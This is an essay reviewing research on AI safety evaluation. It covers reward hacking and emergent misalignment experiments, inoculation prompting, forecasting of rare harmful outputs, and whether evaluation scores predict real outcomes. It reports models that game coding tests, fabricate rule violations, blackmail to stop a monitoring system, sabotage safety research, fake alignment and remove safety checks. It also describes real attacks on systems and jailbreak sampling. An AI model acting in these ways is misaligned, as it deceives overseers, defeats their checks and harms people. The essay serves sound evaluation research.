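The July incidents happened under unusual conditions too. The models had been instructed to hack, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards in customers' versions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security. The company later found that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. In all of them, the models were still trying to complete their assigned exercise and did not try to hide what they had done.

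Most of this is persuasive, but the point about superseded versions is weaker. Anthropic's staff were already using those versions for real work, and some outside customers had access to them. The company learned how serious the problem was only after deploying them. The July incidents also involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which were finished models available to customers, although only trusted partners could use Mythos 5.

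The lower failure rate is most useful to a company that gives Mythos Preview the same jobs, permissions and supervision as it gave Opus 4.6. That company can expect fewer failures, though a more skilled model may still do more damage with the same permissions. But Anthropic's own staff gave Mythos Preview wider powers than earlier models and checked on it less often.

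## When training on small cheating leads to serious misbehaviour

Mythos Preview cheated on some of its training tasks, and Anthropic could not tell what this meant for the model's behaviour in real use. Researchers can study this question by training a model to cheat on minor tasks and then testing whether it also does serious harm. These experiments are the strongest evidence in AI that mild misbehaviour can predict severe misbehaviour, although the link depends heavily on how the model learned to cheat.

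This kind of cheating is called *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a coding task, the score usually depends on whether the model's code passes some tests. A model can write good code, or it can make the test program stop and report success before any test has run. If the scoring program gives both the same high score, training makes both more likely.

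A false pass on a practice exercise does little harm by itself, but Denison and colleagues argued in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) that such cheating could become more serious. They trained models on fairly obvious ways of gaming a task, and the models went on, to some extent, to game tasks in subtler and more elaborate ways. Training on one mild fault can also increase another. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy.

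### Anthropic's experiment

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They trained models on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, with loopholes that a model could exploit. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models learned the tricks in one of two ways. Either the instructions for each task described them, or MacDiarmid's team first trained the model on invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that explained them. One trick was to stop the program early, and another was to return an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with.

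After the models had learned to cheat, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave them six tests of more serious misbehaviour. In one, the model is a trading assistant at an investment firm. It learns that the firm will expand AI trading if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it could fabricate a violation. In another, the firm is about to install a system that can detect misaligned models, and the model has information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the installation.

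The training had rewarded the models only for passing the coding tests, but they also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Some pretended to accept their developers' aims while privately reasoning about different ones. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow fault makes a model misbehave much more widely and seriously.

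The serious misbehaviour appeared at about the same time as the cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026) saw this in *Shallow Beliefs* when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. The model's misalignment score rose as it began to cheat, but did not rise in training runs where it never learned to cheat. Watching for cheating during training would have given a developer useful warning of the serious misbehaviour.

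Ordinary safety training then made the problem harder to see. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the cheating models such training, misbehaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. An evaluator who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had fixed the model.

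### Cheating with permission

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the models, during training, that they were allowed to cheat. Tan and colleagues proposed the name *inoculation prompting* for this technique in 2025. One prompt in Jose and Stastny's replication contains the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case."

The models in Anthropic's experiment still learned to cheat, but their serious misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. For example, a model that misbehaved in 40% of tests without the prompt would misbehave in 4% to 10% of tests with it.

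MacDiarmid and colleagues think this works because the model has already learned from human writing, where cheating tends to go with other kinds of bad conduct. Rewarding the model for cheating may therefore strengthen the other bad conduct too. If the prompt allows the cheating, the model is only following instructions, so the training is less likely to make it dishonest or hostile in general.

Jose and Stastny's replication used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a correct solution would fail. The score in the table combines several measures of serious misbehaviour, and higher is worse.

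| Training | Did the model learn to cheat? | Score for serious misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes closed | No | Low |
| Loopholes open, cheating permitted | Yes | About as low as with loopholes closed |
| Loopholes open, cheating not permitted | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| The same, after training on documents that approve of cheating | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |

For the last row, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. They hoped this would work like the permission in the prompt. The model came to describe cheating favourably and defended that view when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had not seen the documents. The documents alone had made it worse on the blackmail test, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. A model's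 stated view of cheating is therefore a poor predictor of how cheating will affect it.

The models in the last two rows all ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time, so the cheating rate could not distinguish between the two rows. With the training method as the treatment, the cheating rate therefore fails Prentice's second condition for a surrogate.

The cheating rates in these experiments were measured during training, but an evaluator would test the finished model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models cheated almost every time while a training prompt encouraged it, and hardly at all once the prompt was removed. If Anthropic's models behaved the same way, an evaluator who tested them without the prompt would find little cheating in the models that had been given permission to cheat and much more in the others. Ranking the models by their mild failures would then give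 the correct order. The experiments rule out judging a model only by how much it cheated during training, but a test of the finished model might do better.

Inoculation can also leave serious misbehaviour that ordinary tests don't find. Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that explained why. The model then behaved well under ordinary instructions, but when the training prompt reappeared, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. In other experiments, harmless instructions that shared a few words with the training prompt were enough to bring the misalignment back. Most of these experiments trained models on fixed examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning with written reasoning. In their experiments, moving closer to Anthropic's method reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

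Developers may also have trouble choosing the prompt. Anthropic reports that how strongly a prompt encourages a behaviour only roughly predicts how well it will inoculate the model, and that longer training sometimes weakens the inoculation.

### Insecure code and harmless cheating

The term "emergent misalignment" comes from an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025). They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as how to make money quickly. The model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or argued that AI should enslave humans.

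The trained model gave misaligned answers to eight questions about 20% of the time, but the researchers had picked those questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When the researchers reworded the eight questions to look more like coding tasks, the rate rose from 20% to 65%.

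Betley and colleagues trained two comparison models. One was trained on the same requests, answered with secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither became broadly misaligned. The second comparison resembles inoculation prompting because the request gave an innocent reason for the insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues later found that this protection was incomplete too. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class.

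Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on a much larger scale, with more than a million responses. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 openly available models showed it in both of their training runs. Those two had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger models were generally more susceptible. Experiments on small models may therefore understate the risk in large ones.

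They also found that, in the runs where serious misbehaviour appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before their general behaviour became measurably worse. An evaluator who tracked the rate of insecure code would have seen it level off just as the more serious problem began. In Jose and Stastny's runs, by contrast, cheating and misalignment rose together. This difference affects how well the mild fault can serve as a warning, because a measure already near its maximum can't rise much further.

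Insecure code can hurt someone who uses it, so it is not a purely mild fault. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues instead trained models on short example conversations in which an assistant cheated on harmless tasks, many of them unrelated to computers. The models went on to cheat in new tasks, including more realistic ones, and in more blatant ways. Training on harmless cheating also made some models misaligned in other respects, though Schreiber and Goldstein note that this effect was weak or absent in two of the smaller models.

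### Attempts to repeat the result

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with four openly available models from two families, Olmo and GPT-OSS. The models usually learned to cheat, but serious misbehaviour was inconsistent. The table gives results for the Olmo models that learned the tricks from invented documents. The two runs for each model differed only in their random starting point.

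| Model that learned to cheat | Tried to stop the monitoring system | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% |

For each model, the run that was worse on one of the two tests was not the run that was worse on the other. On the other tests, the rates were mostly in single figures. The larger model was clearly more misaligned than a version trained with the loopholes closed, but the evidence for the smaller model was weaker because its comparison model had also become somewhat misaligned.

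Inoculation did not clearly help in this replication, and the highest rates on these two tests came from models trained with inoculation prompts. In a later exchange, Golechha and colleagues agreed that low rates and wide margins of error made this result hard to interpret. Jose and Stastny did find a clear benefit, so the evidence for inoculation from outside Anthropic is positive but limited.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, reports a more direct failure to replicate. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide variety of coding tasks with loopholes and let the models discover the exploits themselves. Both began to cheat often. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. But both models scored close to zero for misalignment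 on Anthropic's six tests, apart from some failures on the monitoring test that Kimi had also shown before the training.

Yudelson and Ivanov even told the model during training that cheating was terrible and that it must never do it. If the explanation for inoculation is right, this should have made the model more misaligned, because it was disobeying a moral instruction every time it cheated. The model kept cheating but became no more misaligned.

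Both models became misaligned when the researchers trained them on examples of insecure code, so they were not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a collection of separate tricks, whereas the invented documents in Anthropic's experiment may have taught the model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps that of a malicious character. They also admit that their training may have been too weak.

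*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, compared two versions of a model from the o3-mini family. One had learned to cheat on about 80% of coding tasks because its grader was weak, while the other had a stricter grader and almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on a test of malicious or illegal behaviour. But the version that cheated was more likely to give confident answers that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks when they got in the way of its goal. The cheating was therefore a warning sign for some serious behaviours but not for others.

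Wang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating. The model scored 0% on the same test, but a pattern they associate with a "toxic persona" was stronger than in a comparison model. In other experiments, strengthening this pattern made GPT-4o misaligned. Measuring the pattern might give an earlier warning than counting bad answers, though the evidence from the cheating model is only suggestive.

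### Comparing released models

Most evaluators compare finished models from several companies and have no control over their training. People already compare models by their tendency to cheat. According to *Reward-Hacking* (2026), the security company Gray Swan publishes a tracker that shows, among other things, which models are most prone to reward hacking. In December 2026, Cawley reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Many readers will draw the inference stated in that title.

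The training experiments give only limited support for using cheating rates to compare models' risk of serious misbehaviour. They raised one model's cheating rate from almost zero to, in some cases, nearly 100%. Two released models might cheat on 2% and 4% of tasks and also differ in size, training data and safety training. The developer of the one that cheats less might have closed the loopholes in its training tasks, which also prevented the serious misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiment. Or the developer might have trained it specifically to pass tests for cheating, with no effect on its other behaviour, much as some heart drugs removed extra beats without preventing deaths.

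Researchers have to compare many released models to find out what ordinary differences between them mean. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine companies on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from flattery to long-term sabotage. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54, and one general factor accounted for 60% of the variation in scores.

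This is the best evidence that mild and severe misbehaviour go together in released models. But a correlation of 0.54 means a model's score on one behaviour explains only about 29% of the variation in another (0.54² ≈ 0.29). Self-preservation, which includes resisting shutdown, was slightly negatively related to the general factor, and sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability) was only weakly related to it. Most models scored near the maximum for refusing harmful content, so this familiar measure did little to distinguish them.

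Petrova and Burden point out that developers may train against many kinds of misbehaviour at once. A company that spends heavily on safety would then do well on all of them, even if they had separate causes. The correlation would be useful while companies worked this way, but it could break down if a company concentrated on the behaviours that evaluators count. The general factor also shared about half of its variation with model capability. The severe behaviours occurred in simulated scenarios, so the study can't show which models would cause real harm.

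Correlations from a few dozen models can also be unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment measure among 21 models, but 0.07 among 19 models added later and −0.16 for all 40. The audit also checked whether scores on tests for AI agents predicted how well models resisted jailbreaks. A test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks had the strongest association, while two others, on judging risks and resisting planted instructions, added no significant information. A safety score can therefore predict some kinds of failure but not others.

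How often a released model cheats also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A ranking of models tested alone might not hold when companies use them in teams.

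A high rate of cheating is a good reason to investigate a model further, because several experiments have found worse behaviour in models that cheat. A low rate is less informative about serious misbehaviour, because safety training can remove misbehaviour in simple tests while leaving some in more realistic ones, and a developer can reduce cheating without addressing its cause.

A mild failure is more informative about a severe one if both have the same cause. Anthropic added a test of this kind after its models attacked real systems. The test is a misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. A model that breaks the rules does no real harm, but it makes the same kind of choice that led to the real attacks.

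## Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

Evaluators can keep the severe failure as the endpoint and estimate its probability before they have seen it, instead of looking for a milder failure with the same cause. This is possible because a language model's output is partly random. The same prompt might produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer, so an evaluator who reads a single reply will almost always record a refusal.

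Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak, to five openly available models. They first generated one fixed reply per question from each model by taking the most likely next word at every step. They then collected 10,000 replies per question from each model by sampling the next word at random. They used an automated judge to identify harmful replies.

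| Questions with at least one harmful reply | Single most likely reply | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 looked almost equally safe when tested with one reply per question, but with 10,000 replies per question, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to nearly three times as many questions as Phi-4.

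### Extending a line from the worst test queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one reply to it shows a particular behaviour. They measure this probability on a small set of test queries and forecast the highest value it will reach among a much larger number of queries after release.

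Researchers can calculate the chance that a model will produce an exact harmful sentence, even if it is one in a billion, without waiting for the model to produce it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can choose the sentence in advance and multiply the probabilities of its words.

Jones and colleagues then convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

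*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, one in 100 has −1.5, and one half has 0.4. The score has no upper limit as *p* approaches 1, so a forecast made on this scale can never give a probability above 100%.

The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large number of independent draws follows one of only three types of distribution, whatever the draws themselves look like. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the upper tail thins out at a steady rate. Each fixed increase in the score divides the share of queries above it by the same factor. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, then for high scores

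log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*,

where *a* is negative. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds:

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*.

The forecast is a straight line when plotted against log *n*. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with training, where language models' errors fall in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Trying more queries is also a kind of search for a better result. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the tail is straight.

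The researchers fit the line to only the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score corresponds to a rate of about one query in 1,000, and the tenth highest to about one in 100. They estimate the line's coefficients, *a* and *b*, by ordinary least squares, then extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release.

If the fit gave *a* = −4.6 and *b* = −16.1 (invented numbers), the score would rise by 0.5 each time the number of queries grew tenfold.

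| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

Evaluators who read one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no failures, and by the rule of three they could conclude only that the failure rate was probably below 0.3%. The line predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the harmful sentence about one time in 15. Across all 100,000 queries, there is a 46% chance that at least one reply contains it, and with a million queries this is almost certain.

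### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 sentences containing information about dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each sentence, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries that might draw out the information. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked the forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the version of each from before safety training.

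The paper compares the method with a log-normal fit, which essentially fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses its tail to estimate the extremes. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (about 250) |
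| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 4,500) |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 330) |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally very wrong. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

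For a safety decision, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. The line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Going from 100 test queries to 1,000 also reduced the line's average error more, by 0.68 compared with only 0.08 for the log-normal fit.

The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs such as sales or medical assistance, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. A developer would most need a forecast when no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases, the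 errors rose to 14 points for the method and 18 for the log-normal fit.

### When the test misses the tail

A line fitted to ten points does not show that the tail stays straight. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested this on real user prompts marked as toxic, with 11 models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. They forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend with model size.

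This was a harsh test because the forecasts used only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as Jones and colleagues' smallest test. An offensive first word is also not a severe outcome. But Schwarzer and Niekum identify three causes of such errors. Some of the error is noise, since the ten highest scores vary from one test to the next, which tends to make forecasts too high. The tail may also curve up or down beyond the scores seen in the test. The most dangerous error occurs when the test contains no example of a rare kind of query that appears after release.

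In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to a test with no attacks describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits them. If a model's behaviour on common queries is unrelated to its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based on the common queries can predict the rare behaviour.

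Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures follow the line. With a small model instructed never to reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. In their first attempt with the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved in all 12 training runs and the chance of an offensive first word fell almost to zero. But the models the researchers checked could no longer give a usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts, and mostly produced asterisks. The researchers did not count these runs as evidence for their method. A gentler version of the training kept nearly all ordinary replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of about three.

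### Different queries and determined attackers

Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can differ very little by standard statistical measures and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their most extreme scores. A developer therefore can't rule out such a gap by checking that the test resembles real use on average.

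Small changes in wording can also greatly affect how likely a model is to reply harmfully. Angell and colleagues had an AI model rephrase harmful questions in 25 ways without attempting a jailbreak. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply from less than one in a million to 19%.

The forecasts also assume that attackers don't adapt. The queries in Jones and colleagues' tests didn't depend on how the model had answered other queries, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a query that was once one in a million can quickly become common.

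Forecasting is easier when an attacker keeps repeating the same attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used 100 attempts per harmful question to predict the share of questions on which an attack would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one technique succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

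### What counts as the severe output

The probability of one exact sentence doesn't count other wordings of the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, collecting 100 to 500 replies to each query and counting those that contained a keyword for the substance. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When the worst query passed 50% only in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

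The keyword is itself a surrogate endpoint, because a reply can contain it in instructions that don't work, or give dangerous help without using it. Evaluators therefore still have to assume that the text they count corresponds to harm. They also have to name the behaviour in advance, so they can't forecast a failure they haven't thought of.

Angell and colleagues replaced the keyword with an automated judge of the whole reply. To avoid collecting thousands of replies per question, they used *importance sampling*, making a rare event more common during the test and then correcting for it. They altered the model's internal activity so that it refused less often, then weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. If a reply is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, it counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 replies,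 they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than with ordinary sampling.

They then used 30% of their 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst case among the rest, with good results. But they appear to have split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original question would have been in both groups. Predicting responses to new questions would be harder. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually don't have for commercial models. The judge can also make mistakes.

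### Other ways to estimate rare outputs

Importance sampling was also the most successful approach in an earlier study, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often random text would make very small models, with one to four layers, produce a particular word or part of a word. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, but limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

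Wu and Hilton's importance sampling searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely. Their other method fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extended it to the rare output. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. It also doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure, which would help if the trigger were too obscure for any search to find. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work, again with single-word outputs, which are far simpler than the behaviours that worry developers.

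Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied a rare-event method to two recent commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. Their method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme replies, generates similar prompts and repeats. If three rounds each keep the top tenth, and half of the final group passes the chosen limit, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. The method needed as few as 200 replies. But the behaviour they measured in these two models was writing far too much, and their prompts were artificial strings of words, so the results don't estimate how often any behaviour occurs in real use.

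OpenAI took almost the opposite approach, using realistic queries but with less ability to detect rare events. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and compared its rate of misbehaviour with the rate after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a form of reward hacking that happened 21 times as often as predicted, probably because the simulation did not fully match the real product.

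Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. A behaviour just below that level could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues consider traditional stress tests crucial for such risks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulations as an addition to those tests.

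## Testing whether an evaluation score predicts the real outcome

A developer could perfectly forecast how often a model will produce harmful text and still not know whether reducing that text reduces harm. Medical researchers answer the same question about a surrogate endpoint by testing for trial-level surrogacy across many treatments. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) adapts this test to products built on language models.

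Schultzberg works at Spotify, and the paper is about commercial decisions rather than safety. A product team that rewrites a prompt or switches models can score the new version on a fixed set of tasks, or it can run an A/B test, which gives users the old or the new version at random and compares what happens. The team wants to know which changes it can release on the score alone. The running example is a customer support assistant. Its score is the share of replies that an AI judge rates as resolving the customer's problem correctly under the company's policy. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human agent and who don't get in touch again within seven days.

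### Four kinds of validity

People who call an evaluation "valid" may mean any of four things.

| Level | Question | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Does the judge agree with people about individual replies? | Human labels on a sample of replies |
| Cross-system | Does the score rank different models as people would? | Benchmark results compared with people's preferences |
| Unit | Within one A/B test, does the change affect a user's outcome only through that user's score? | Score and outcome for the same users |
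| Trial | Across many changes, do score gains predict outcome gains? | Score changes paired with outcome changes |

Developers mostly check whether a score agrees with human judgments of individual outputs and whether it ranks different systems as people would. But an automated judge could agree with people about every reply while customers still gave up because the correct replies were too long. A score could also correctly rank a strong model above a weak one and still be useless for choosing between two prompts for the same model.

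Unit-level validity is Prentice's condition for a surrogate. Teams can't check it in most AI evaluations because the score comes from test tasks and the outcome comes from users, so no user has both. Even if they could, the result wouldn't be enough to make the decision. Schultzberg proves this with a construction that reduces to four equally likely changes to a product.

| Change | Effect on score | Effect on outcome per point of score | Effect on outcome |
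|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +½ | +1 |
| D | +2 | −½ | −1 |

Each change affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's condition holds in all four A/B tests. But a one-point rise in the score could come from A or B, and a two-point rise could come from C or D. In both cases, the chance that the outcome improved is 50%, the same as it would be without knowing the score.

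Prentice's condition can also fail when a change's effect on the score perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome. Suppose every change raises the average outcome by as much as it raises the average score, but individual users' scores and outcomes also vary for unrelated reasons. A user's score is then only a rough sign of which version that user got, so knowing the version still helps to predict the outcome.

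### Removing the noise

To test for trial-level surrogacy, a team collects past changes for which it has both an evaluation and an A/B test, and plots the change in outcome against the change in score. The strength of the relationship is

*R*² = *C*² / (*V*ₛ × *V*ₒ),

where *V*ₛ and *V*ₒ are the variances of the true effects on the score and the outcome, and *C* is their covariance. An *R*² of 1 means that the effect on the score determines the effect on the outcome exactly, and 0 means that it gives no help (at least along a straight line).

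The team can only estimate these effects, because every evaluation uses a limited number of tasks and every A/B test a limited number of users. The estimation errors inflate both measured variances, but they don't bias the covariance as long as the two measurements share no data.

In the support example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the observed variance is real. True effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and error adds another 0.09, so only half is real. A true *R*² of 0.6 then shows up as

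0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that relied on the uncorrected estimate would conclude that a fairly good score was nearly useless. The team can correct the estimate by subtracting the error variances, which it can calculate from the standard errors of its own tests. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true *R*² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, and the corrected one was too high by 0.03. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

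### Ship, reject or test

Schultzberg turns the relationship into a decision rule by assuming that true effects follow a bell curve. In the support example, the predicted effect on the outcome after a score change of *x* percentage points is

0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5),

with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the team accepts at most a 10% chance that a change it ships fails to improve the outcome, the prediction has to be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero. That happens when the score rises by 2.94 points or more. By the same reasoning, the team can reject a change that lowers the score by 3.02 points or more. It has to run an A/B test on everything in between.

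| True *R*² | Score gain needed to ship | Shipped | Rejected | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an *R*² of 0.9, better than most of the medical surrogates discussed earlier, the team would have to test more than half of its changes. These figures also assume that the team knows the exact relationship between score and outcome. When simulated teams had to estimate that relationship from 100 past changes and aimed for at most 5% bad releases, one team in five chose a rule that exceeded the limit. With 400 past changes, 6% of teams did.

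The past changes also have to resemble the next one. Pooling two kinds of change can produce an *R*² of 0.81 even when score and outcome are unrelated within each kind, if one kind lowers both by three points on average and the other raises both by three. The pooled figure reflects only the difference between the two kinds, so it doesn't help in choosing between two changes of the same kind. Schultzberg considers comparisons across AI models the extreme case, because the models differ so much in capability. This objection applies to the correlations that Petrova and Burden found across 24 released models.

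### A judge that treats the two versions differently

An AI judge that makes errors at the same rates on both versions distorts the comparison only slightly. If it passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, the measured difference between the versions is 15% smaller than the true difference but has the same sign.

Now suppose the new version writes in a style the judge likes less, so the judge passes only 87% of its good replies. The true share of good replies rises from 63% to 65%, but the judge passes 58.55% of the old version's replies and 58.30% of the new version's. A real gain of 2 points therefore looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Scoring more replies only makes the team more confident in the wrong answer. One known cause of such a bias is that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves.

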